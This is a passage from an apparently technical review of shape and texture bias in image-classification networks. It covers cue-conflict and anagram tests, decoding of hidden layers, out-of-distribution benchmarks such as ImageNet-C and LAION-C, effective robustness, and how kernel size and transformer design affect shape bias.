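Other checks don't depend on expectations about training. Across classes, accuracy on the shape images correlated positively with accuracy on depth maps of the same objects, and accuracy on the texture images with accuracy on textures synthesised by another method. BagNets are CNNs whose units each receive input from only a small square of the image, so they have almost no access to an object's outline. The BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected if the images separate the two cues.

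The balance between the cues is harder to interpret than the change in either one. Shape scores come from images of clocks and hourglasses, and texture scores from images of strawberries and cheetahs, so the baseline's nearly equal scores of 0.56 and 0.57 depend partly on how hard each set of categories is. The shape images are also white line drawings on black, very unlike photographs. Training on unusual images might raise a network's shape score just by making it better at handling drawings.

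### The arrangement of the parts

A network can recognise a line drawing of an hourglass from its whole outline or from one characteristic curve. To test whether it uses the whole outline, an experimenter has to keep the pieces of a picture the same and change only their positions. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* does this with pictures made of 16 square pieces. The same pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

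A diffusion model makes these pairs by removing noise from an image step by step. At each step, it estimates what noise to remove to make the first arrangement look like a wolf and the second look like an elephant. It then combines the two estimates, so the same pieces gradually form both pictures.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly. A network that responded only to the pieces, regardless of their positions, would give the same answer for both pictures, so it could never get both right. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise merely because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

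The standard ResNet-50 scored 17%, and the best of the 86 networks came close to the human score. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this score. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 24%, while one of the same size trained on images and captions (SigLIP) scored 78%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 76% and 75%. The published scores are consistent with a set of 72 pairs. If so, each pair is worth 1.4 points and small differences between networks mean little, but the 54-point gap between the two transformers is far too large for this to affect the comparison.

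A network might in principle take a shortcut by detecting the new edges that form where two pieces meet. These local edges are evidently not enough to score well. BagNets have access to them but not to the whole image, and the three that were tested scored between 1% and 6%, even though they classify 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

Further evidence comes from experiments on self-attention in DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer that scored 61%. Its score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could use information only from patches at most one or two steps away. Blocking only the nearby patches had almost no effect. The network therefore names these pictures by combining information from distant parts of the image.

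Networks trained on stylised images or with adversarial training had a much higher shape bias than their standard counterparts, but their Configural Shape Scores rose only slightly or not at all. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Kim and colleagues found, however, that stylised training raised sensitivity to line drawings from 0.56 to as much as 0.73. These findings suggest that stylised training teaches a network to use contours but teaches it little about how they fit together.

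The anagrams look like paintings in black on grey, but unfamiliarity with paintings is probably not the main cause of the low scores. Stylised training exposes a network to painted surfaces, and it hardly helped. Unfamiliarity may still contribute, because a network trained only on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf even if it uses the arrangement. This would give SigLIP an advantage, since captioned images from the web probably include many paintings.

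*Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how a network's sensitivity changes when global shape is degraded, according to Kim and colleagues.

Relying on the arrangement of an image's parts is different from being able to use it, as tests on people show. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled photographs on a 3 × 3 grid, people kept 97% of their accuracy. They hardly needed the arrangement there, because a single piece showing an elephant's trunk is enough to identify the elephant. In an anagram, no single piece identifies the object, and people can then use the arrangement, while a standard ResNet-50 mostly cannot.

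### Shape in the hidden layers

A network that classifies by texture may have lost shape information during processing, or it may retain that information but give it little weight. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and showed them the cue-conflict images. They then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, to decode each image's shape category from the activity in one layer, and another to decode its texture. They tested both classifiers on images made from objects and texture pictures that were not in the training set. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

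A simple classifier applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer named the shape correctly on 77.9% of images and the texture on 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. This ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape on only 15.7% of the images and the texture on 44.9%, so its output mostly didn't follow the shape even though the simple classifier could usually identify it.

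Some shape information is lost near the end of the network. In AlexNet, shape decoding became less accurate through the final fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, its accuracy fell after global average pooling. This step averages each feature map over its positions and so discards where each pattern occurred, which would be expected to remove some shape information.

Decoding is an easy test to pass, because the linear classifier is trained on labels and can pick out a faint signal that the network does not use. Hermann and colleagues also tried a method with no such training. For each cue-conflict image, they found the images with the most similar activity near the end of a ResNet-50 and used the categories of these neighbours to classify it. The assigned category matched the texture for 60.5% of images and the shape for 4.3%. Activity in that layer is therefore similar mainly for images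 that share a texture, even if it still contains some information about shape.

The network may not have learned the shape information that can be decoded from it. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers, including the early ones, where the activity still resembles the image. An outline visible in the pixels remains decodable until a later step removes it. High decoding accuracy therefore shows that the early steps preserve shape, but is weaker evidence that the network uses it.

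Burgert and colleagues cite *Shape or Texture* (Islam and colleagues, 2021) and other work for the general point that deeper layers contain shape features that aren't consistently used for classification.

### Which verdicts on texture bias conflict

The title of Geirhos and colleagues' paper calls ImageNet-trained CNNs "biased towards texture", while the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper calls them "not biased towards texture". These claims mostly concern different quantities. A ResNet-50 can prefer texture when shape and texture conflict and still keep most of its accuracy when texture is reduced. The two papers agree that texture bias is not a fixed property of CNNs. Burgert and colleagues argue this point, and Geirhos and colleagues had already changed the bias by training on stylised images.

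They do disagree about why CNNs choose the texture category. Burgert and colleagues suspect that the networks were following the contour fragments in the texture cue rather than the texture itself. Their experiment doesn't settle this, since none of its images contain conflicting cues. A direct test would need cue-conflict images whose textures contain no contours of the object that supplied the texture. The dispute is also partly about definitions, because a fragment 37 pixels wide may contain both the curve of an ear and a patch of fur, and recognising it could count as using either local shape or coarse texture.

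Hermann and colleagues found that shape is decodable. This is consistent with both sides, because a network can encode one cue while its classifications depend more on another.

Adversarial training gives conflicting results that the different definitions do not fully explain. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the network with the highest shape bias, 74%, had a shape sensitivity of 0.43 and a texture sensitivity of 0.51. Both are below the baseline, but shape sensitivity fell further, whereas texture sensitivity should have fallen further if the network had simply become worse at textures. The network therefore leans strongly towards shape on one set of pictures and slightly towards texture on the other. The pictures may be responsible, since thin white lines are a different kind of shape from the broad masses that survive style transfer, and a network could handle one well and the other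 badly.

The tests largely agree that a standard CNN makes little use of an object's overall shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when nine large pieces of a photograph were shuffled, and it identified both pictures in only 17% of the anagram pairs. This part of the texture hypothesis has held up better than the claim that a standard CNN depends on surface texture.

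## How out-of-distribution generalisation is measured

ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a network can score well on them while making little use of an object's overall shape. To find out whether this is a weakness, researchers test networks under distribution shift, using images that come from a different source than the training images or have been processed in a way that the training images have not. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines the relevant kind of shift as a change in P(X), how often each image occurs, without a change in P(Y|X), the correct label for a given image. For example, pencil drawings of elephants are rare in ImageNet, but their correct label is still "elephant".

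### Detection and attack

OOD generalisation means classifying such a drawing correctly. OOD detection is a different task, though researchers describe it in almost the same terms. In detection, the network should flag an object that belongs to none of its classes as unfamiliar instead of assigning it a class. The test sets also have confusingly similar names. ImageNet-A tests whether a network can classify difficult photographs, while ImageNet-O tests OOD detectors (*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2025).

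A detection benchmark usually mixes ImageNet's validation images, which count as familiar, with images from elsewhere. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) argues that images from elsewhere may also differ in ways unrelated to their class, and that a detector can exploit these differences. Some of the validation images also don't belong to any ImageNet class. A recent project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 and found no suitable class for 2,597, or 5.2%, far more than the ImageNet organisers' own check of the labels had suggested. These images also distort ordinary accuracy, because a network is marked correct on them only if it reproduces a wrong label.

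An adversarial attack alters an image to make one particular network fail. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's error, applies it and repeats the process, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. One typical limit is 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and a change that small is very hard to see. The attacker computes new images for every network, so there is no fixed test set.

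A network that is more resistant to attack can be worse at OOD generalisation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on attacked images. The standard network correctly classified 76% of ordinary photographs, 42% of photographs with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, and 21% of attacked photographs. The corresponding figures for the network trained on attacked images were 62%, 32% and about 60%.

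### What each test set changes

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to create it. The table lists the main test sets for networks trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | What changes | Classes | The object's usual texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure | 1,000 | Present |
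| ObjectNet | Unusual poses and backgrounds | 113 shared with ImageNet | Present |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 | Present |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 1,000 | Damaged to varying degrees |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Ten further corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C | 1,000 | Damaged to varying degrees |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, embroidery, toys, cartoons | 200 | Mostly replaced |
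| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 1,000 | Mostly absent |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs repainted in the style of random paintings | 1,000 | Replaced at random |

ImageNet-V2 is the test set closest to ImageNet. It was built about a decade later by following the original procedure, yet networks score several points lower on it. Bad labels are unlikely to explain the drop, because people do about equally well on the old and new photographs. Taori and colleagues treat ImageNet-V2 as a distribution shift because of the drop, whereas *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) groups it with the in-distribution tests.

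ImageNet-A is difficult because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, selected from a large number of labelled downloads. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among highly accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later networks therefore closed the gap quickly, and a low score may reflect similarity to ResNet-50 more than difficulty with hard photographs in general.

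ImageNet-C applies 15 main types of corruption and four extra ones to every validation image, each at five severities. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* counts 15 types and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts all 19, so averages from different papers may cover different corruptions. The published images are JPEG files, so compression adds some further damage. Taori and colleagues ran most corruptions twice, once from these files and once computed in memory.

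ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* lets networks choose only among its 200 classes. This is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the fair comparison is with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch avoids this problem because it covers all 1,000 classes, with 50 images for each, according to *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025).

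Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch favour shape by design, and ImageNet-R largely does too. An embroidered dog, for example, has a dog's outline but the texture of thread. A network that relies on shape should do better on these three sets almost by definition, so its success there is weak evidence that it would also cope with fog or an unusual camera angle. ImageNet-C favours shape less clearly, because heavy blur destroys the texture of fur but also softens outlines, and a change in brightness preserves both. Stylized-ImageNet is also not OOD for a network trained on stylised images.

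### Accuracy on the line

Networks that score higher on ImageNet usually score higher on shifted test sets too. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions. Among the 78 standard networks, which used no extra training data and no technique aimed at robustness, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and ObjectNet accuracy nearly as well (r² = 0.95).

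The relation is close to a straight line if both accuracies are on a logit scale:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

This scale stretches the ends of the range, where progress is harder. The step from 90% to 95% is almost twice as long as the step from 50% to 60%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models, using the similar probit scale. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, R² was 0.996. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. Much older methods, such as classifying an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line. Existing theory doesn't predict this regularity and gives only wide limits on how far apart the two accuracies can be.

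If a new training recipe raises shape bias, ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-V2 accuracy together, the ImageNet-V2 gain may be what the linear trend between the two accuracies predicts from the ImageNet gain, with no contribution from shape.

The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, though it was good for images with added fog (R² = 0.990). *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which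 the two accuracies were sometimes inversely related.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary networks. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% under the shift, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Neither comparison is quite fair, because networks with different standard accuracy should differ under the shift as well. Effective robustness compares each network with the line instead:

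ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here acc_ID(f) is network f's in-distribution accuracy and acc_OOD(f) is its accuracy under the shift. The baseline β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of a standard network with in-distribution accuracy x. Researchers estimate it by fitting the line logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b to the standard networks, where w is the slope and b the intercept. A network on this line has ρ = 0.

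For example, the most accurate network in the study, an EfficientNet called NoisyStudent trained on 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points, only about an eighth of the predicted drop.

Three copies of the standard ResNet-50 in the same study had effective robustness of −0.77, −0.56 and −0.36 on ImageNet-V2, although none had special robustness training. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two recipes is therefore very weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

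A network can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. A ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had an effective robustness of 1.4 points on ImageNet-V2, higher than NoisyStudent's, but its ImageNet accuracy was 60.2%, against 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50. It did slightly better on ImageNet-V2 than its low ImageNet accuracy predicts, but still classified far fewer of the photographs correctly than the standard network. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the network's OOD accuracy minus that of the same network without the intervention. A useful training technique should raise both measures.

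### Networks with different training data

The baseline uses ImageNet accuracy as in-distribution accuracy for every network in the comparison. ImageNet is not in-distribution for a network such as CLIP, whose training images come from the web.

Shi and colleagues show how much the assumption matters. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC networks appeared more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, and the ImageNet networks appeared more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the networks that appeared more robust had trained on data unlike the baseline test. They did relatively badly on that test, so the line predicted a low OOD score for them, which they exceeded.

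Their remedy is to use both in-distribution accuracies, x and y, and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The table shows average effective robustness, in percentage points, for networks trained on ImageNet and on 15 million captioned web images from LAION.

| Training data | Test | Baseline from ImageNet only | Baseline from ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
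| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 |
| ImageNet | Average of four tests | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION | Average of four tests | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also fits the data much better, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like networks have no effective robustness advantage once the comparison accounts for their training data. However, some of the advantage remained in networks that they had not used to fit the plane. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the advantage on ImageNet-R shrank from 39.8 points to 7.5.

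The second baseline, accuracy on held-out LAION images, probably reflects some skill with drawings, because LAION images come from the open web, which is full of drawings and cartoons. If so, adjusting for it removes part of the ability that ImageNet-R tests. A value of zero means that the LAION networks do as well on drawings as their two in-distribution scores predict. They may still handle drawings much better than an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy, as the large values in the third column suggest.

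The method also requires a test set for each network's training data, which many companies keep private. Shi and colleagues had no human labels for YFCC and LAION, so they assigned labels by matching captions to class names.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Gavrikov and Keuper compared the test sets using 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, with no data from outside ImageNet. For each pair of tests they computed a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the networks in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with most of the other tests, and accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar had a slightly higher average of 0.83.

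These averages exclude Stylized-ImageNet and the PGD attack, because neither showed a significant correlation with ImageNet or ImageNet-C-bar. A network's performance on corrupted images therefore poorly predicts its performance on images with random textures. A combined score can hide this. Gavrikov and Keuper average Stylized-ImageNet with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch into a "concepts" score, although Stylized-ImageNet ranks the networks differently from most other tests.

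Even the agreement between the other tests may come largely from ImageNet accuracy, which raises scores on all of them. Taori and colleagues removed its influence by correlating effective robustness instead of raw accuracy, and left out the standard networks. Robustness on ImageNet-V2 then had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Stylized images were no better than a middling corruption at predicting robustness to natural shifts, with correlations of 0.32 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.24 for ObjectNet. The two studies used different networks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent.

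How much a training method appears to improve robustness can depend heavily on the test. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images. Its effective robustness was 14.2 points on corruptions and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but −0.1 on ImageNet-V2, so a test on ImageNet-V2 alone would have shown no benefit.

### When a test set stops being unfamiliar

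A test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) only in relation to particular training data. ImageNet contains few blurred or heavily compressed photographs, so ImageNet-C is a fair test of OOD generalisation for a network trained on ImageNet alone. Web collections contain many of both. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A network trained on LAION may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to recognise blurred objects from examples, without generalising to a new kind of image. The same can happen on a smaller scale when a training augmentation resembles a test corruption.

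Renditions raise the same difficulty. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures did extremely well on ImageNet-R, but Taori and colleagues didn't know how many of those pictures were paintings or cartoons. Li and colleagues cite later experiments that found overlap between LAION and style-based test sets.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds a related weakness in benchmarks for domain generalisation, where a network is trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on another. The kinds within each benchmark are poorly separated, and CLIP scored highly without any training on the benchmarks, possibly because it had seen similar images in pretraining. The paper instead fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a wider range of shifts. Fine-tuning doesn't undo CLIP's earlier exposure, however, so the new test is harder but still not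 clearly OOD.

Li and colleagues took a different route and invented distortions that are unlikely to exist on the web. Their test set, LAION-C, has six:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the picture and its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws it as bent vertical segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
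- Stickers pastes pieces of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths and tests networks on 16 broad categories. Li and colleagues designed Glitched and Vertical Lines to destroy texture, and Mosaic and Stickers to cause errors in networks that rely on local detail. Like Stylized-ImageNet, LAION-C therefore somewhat favours networks that use global shape.

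Li and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained networks than ImageNet-C. Networks are less accurate on LAION-C, and its distance from LAION, computed from CLIP features, is about 70, against about 40 for ImageNet-C. Low accuracy is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because a distortion can also make an image hard to classify by erasing the object. To check for this, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on training images with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on Mosaic and from 25% to 67% on Stickers, which suggests that much of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there. The experiment also shows that familiarity with a distortion can greatly improve a network's accuracy on it while hardly changing its accuracy on undistorted images (99.8% before fine-tuning and 99.2% after).

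Nineteen people also took the test. The best network roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the best networks have become better at handling unexpected images. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because it takes the best of 58 models for each distortion and the best of only 19 people. Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that the networks rely on shape as people do. Their errors agreed only weakly to moderately with people's, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks use the background. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because it would lose its value as an OOD test if they did.

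## What the architecture contributes

The filters of a standard CNN are only a few pixels wide, which is enough to detect fur but not the outline of a cat. Convolution itself might therefore make CNNs follow texture on cue-conflict images. Alternatively, a CNN may be able to learn either cue and end up with texture because training on ImageNet favours it. If convolution is responsible, texture should be easier than shape for CNNs to learn even without ImageNet, and networks built differently should favour texture less after the same training.

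### Learning one cue at a time

Hermann and colleagues tested how easily CNNs learn to classify images by shape and by texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, instead of on ImageNet. The correct label was the shape in one version of the task and the texture in the other. They repeated the training with 5% to 100% of the images to see whether one task needed fewer examples.

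The images came from three sets. The first was the cue-conflict set of Geirhos and colleagues. The second came from ImageNet-C, with the object's class as the "shape" and the type of corruption, such as fog, as the "texture". The third consisted of Navon letters, which the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. Each is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture.

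The Navon letters give the fairest comparison, because both cues are the same 26 letters at different scales and a perfect classifier would make no mistakes on either task. In the other two sets, nobody knows how much of each cue survives in the images, so a gap in accuracy might come from the images rather than the network. Hermann and colleagues tested shape classification with small letters that were absent from training, and texture classification with large letters that were absent, so the networks could not succeed by memorising combinations.

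Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and less training. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from the inductive bias of CNNs. As a control, they trained a BagNet limited to 17-pixel squares. It learned texture better than shape on both the Navon letters and the cue-conflict images, so the shape task requires information from a wider area, which ordinary CNNs can evidently collect.

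The experiment shows that CNNs can learn shape, but it provides less evidence about which cue they favour. Only one cue predicted the label in each task, whereas both do in an ordinary photograph, and a CNN could still tend to rely on texture when either cue would work. The small letters in the Navon task are also shapes, so the task compares large shapes with small ones more than outlines with surfaces such as fur.

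### How far small patches go

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced the BagNets to test what information a network needs to classify ImageNet images. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position. Each unit in the last convolutional layer therefore receives input from a square of only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels. A linear classifier computes 1,000 class scores for every square, and the network averages these scores over the image. The average does not depend on where each square lies, so a BagNet has no information about how the squares are arranged.

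Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives their top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
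| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

A BagNet that sees only 9-by-9-pixel patches reaches three-quarters of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. On Stylized-ImageNet it reaches only about an eighth of ResNet-50's accuracy, even when trained on that dataset. This shows that tiny patches of ImageNet photographs contain much information about the class, and that Stylized-ImageNet's random painting styles remove most of it. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has little need to learn how the parts of an object fit together.

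Geirhos and colleagues take the last column as evidence that texture alone can't solve Stylized-ImageNet. Strictly, it shows only that small patches aren't enough, and these contain more than texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked at which patches gave the strongest evidence for each class, they found that a BagNet recognises a flamingo by its beak, which is a local shape. It recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The larger patches are also nearly as wide as the 37-pixel pieces that Burgert and colleagues use to test local shape. The high ImageNet scores are therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute about texture and local shape.

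BagNets don't show how an ordinary network behaves, since an ordinary network can use the whole image. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking several separate parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all at once. If a network only adds up the evidence from each part, the effect of masking all the parts should equal the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from this sum, which means that they depend more on interactions between distant parts.

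Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They masked the 100 small patches that mattered most to a BagNet, about an eighth of the picture. The average probability assigned to the leading class fell to 15% for VGG-16, but only to 26% for ResNet-50 and 37% for ResNet-152. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled into texture. That scrambling method doesn't work with ResNets, so they have no comparable figure. VGG-16 thus behaves much like a BagNet, but this shouldn't be generalised to every CNN.

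### Kernels, pooling and attention

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activity. In a deep CNN it may cover the whole picture, but the pixels near its centre usually count for far more than those at its edge. The area that contributes substantially is the effective receptive field. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, cite a theoretical result for its size:

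effective receptive field ∝ K√L

Doubling the width of a network's filters, also called kernels, doubles its effective receptive field, while doubling the number of layers enlarges it by only about 41%. A few large kernels therefore connect distant parts of an object more efficiently than many small ones.

Ding and colleagues built RepLKNet, a CNN with kernels up to 31 positions wide on the feature maps, which are coarser than the image. They measured how much each image pixel contributes to the central unit of the last layer. Half of the contribution came from a square covering 3.2% of the image in ResNet-101, 3.9% in ResNet-152 and 43.2% in RepLKNet.

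These images were 1,024 pixels wide, however, so even the 3.2% square is about 183 pixels across. A square that size would cover two-thirds of a standard 224-pixel image, so an ordinary ResNet probably receives most of the outline, though it may have more difficulty learning to relate the distant parts.

On cue-conflict images, RepLKNet had a much higher shape bias than small-kernel CNNs. A version of RepLKNet with 3 × 3 kernels scored very close to ResNet-152, which also uses 3 × 3 kernels. RepLKNet scored higher than Swin, a transformer that has a similar overall layout but restricts self-attention to local windows. Ding and colleagues conclude that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field and not on self-attention itself. This would also explain why a standard vision transformer, whose attention spans the whole image, has a higher shape bias than Swin.

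The small-kernel version is the best control because it shares RepLKNet's design, but the two models may have been trained for different lengths of time. Ding and colleagues describe a 120-epoch schedule for their comparison of kernel sizes and a 300-epoch schedule for the main RepLKNet, so longer training could explain some of the difference in shape bias.

*FFT-based Dynamic Token Mixer for Vision* (2023) independently found the same trend towards shape as in large-kernel CNNs, at several network sizes. Its networks use Fourier transforms to mix information across the whole image, which is equivalent to using a very large kernel, and have no self-attention in those layers.

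Larger kernels also improved results on some other tasks more than on ImageNet. When Ding and colleagues enlarged RepLKNet's kernels from 3×3 to 31×31, accuracy rose by about one point on ImageNet, while the score for labelling every pixel of a scene rose by about three. They suggest shape bias as a possible reason, and *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) repeats the suggestion. But a wider receptive field could also help directly by bringing in more of the scene's context, and neither paper separates the two effects.

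Pooling can also widen the receptive field. Max-pooling replaces each small window of a feature map with its largest value. Dilation spreads the window's sampling points apart, so a 3 × 3 window with a dilation of 2 spans 5 × 5 positions. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) dilated the max-pooling in a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. They froze the filters and trained only the last layer on six small datasets. They also tested a version with dilated filters that had been pretrained on ImageNet with the dilation in place.

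| Dataset | Standard network | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

There is only weak evidence for Sawada and colleagues' interpretation that dilated pooling shifts the network towards shape. Accuracy rose on only two of the six datasets, and the half-point gain on silhouettes amounts to about 7 of 1,400 images. Accuracy fell on the sketches, which are the most shape-dominated set by their own measure. The large loss on dog breeds might mean that the network uses texture less, or that the frozen filters work badly with pooling they were not trained for. Sawada and colleagues didn't test the network on cue-conflict images, which could have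 helped to distinguish these explanations.

The results with dilated filters are stronger evidence that architecture has an effect. Accuracy rose on all four of the less textured datasets, but higher accuracy on sketches doesn't measure shape bias.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Self-attention usually spans the whole image, so transformers might be expected to use shape more than CNNs do. Several early comparisons on cue-conflict images found this, including an influential study by Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), they based their conclusion on comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation.

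Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four vision transformers with a ResNet-50 from the BiT family. All five were trained on the same large version of ImageNet, and the transformers had the higher shape bias. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that most transformers matched the shape more often than BiT networks did, and the texture less often, so both differences contribute to their higher shape bias.

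These comparisons still change more than the architecture. A base-size vision transformer has more than three times as many weights as a ResNet-50, and Tuli and colleagues followed a separate published recipe for each design. They also fine-tuned one network of each kind on images with distortions such as rotation, blur and noise, and shape bias rose in both. They list 100 epochs of this fine-tuning for the transformer and 5,000 for the ResNet, so the gap in shape bias afterwards can't be attributed to architecture alone.

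The training recipe may not explain the whole difference, though. DeiT's training includes Mixup and CutMix, but Kim and colleagues found that training on blended, cut or masked images didn't raise a ResNet-50's shape bias. So these augmentations alone are unlikely to explain a transformer's higher shape bias.

Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy networks keep when one cue is suppressed. On this measure, their vision transformer closely resembled the ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe. The table also includes several other designs.

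| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Kept without local shape | Kept without texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | CNN | 26 | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | CNN | 29 | 65% | 93% |
| ConvMixer | CNN | 21 | 44% | 82% |
| MobileNetV3 | CNN | 5 | 22% | 76% |
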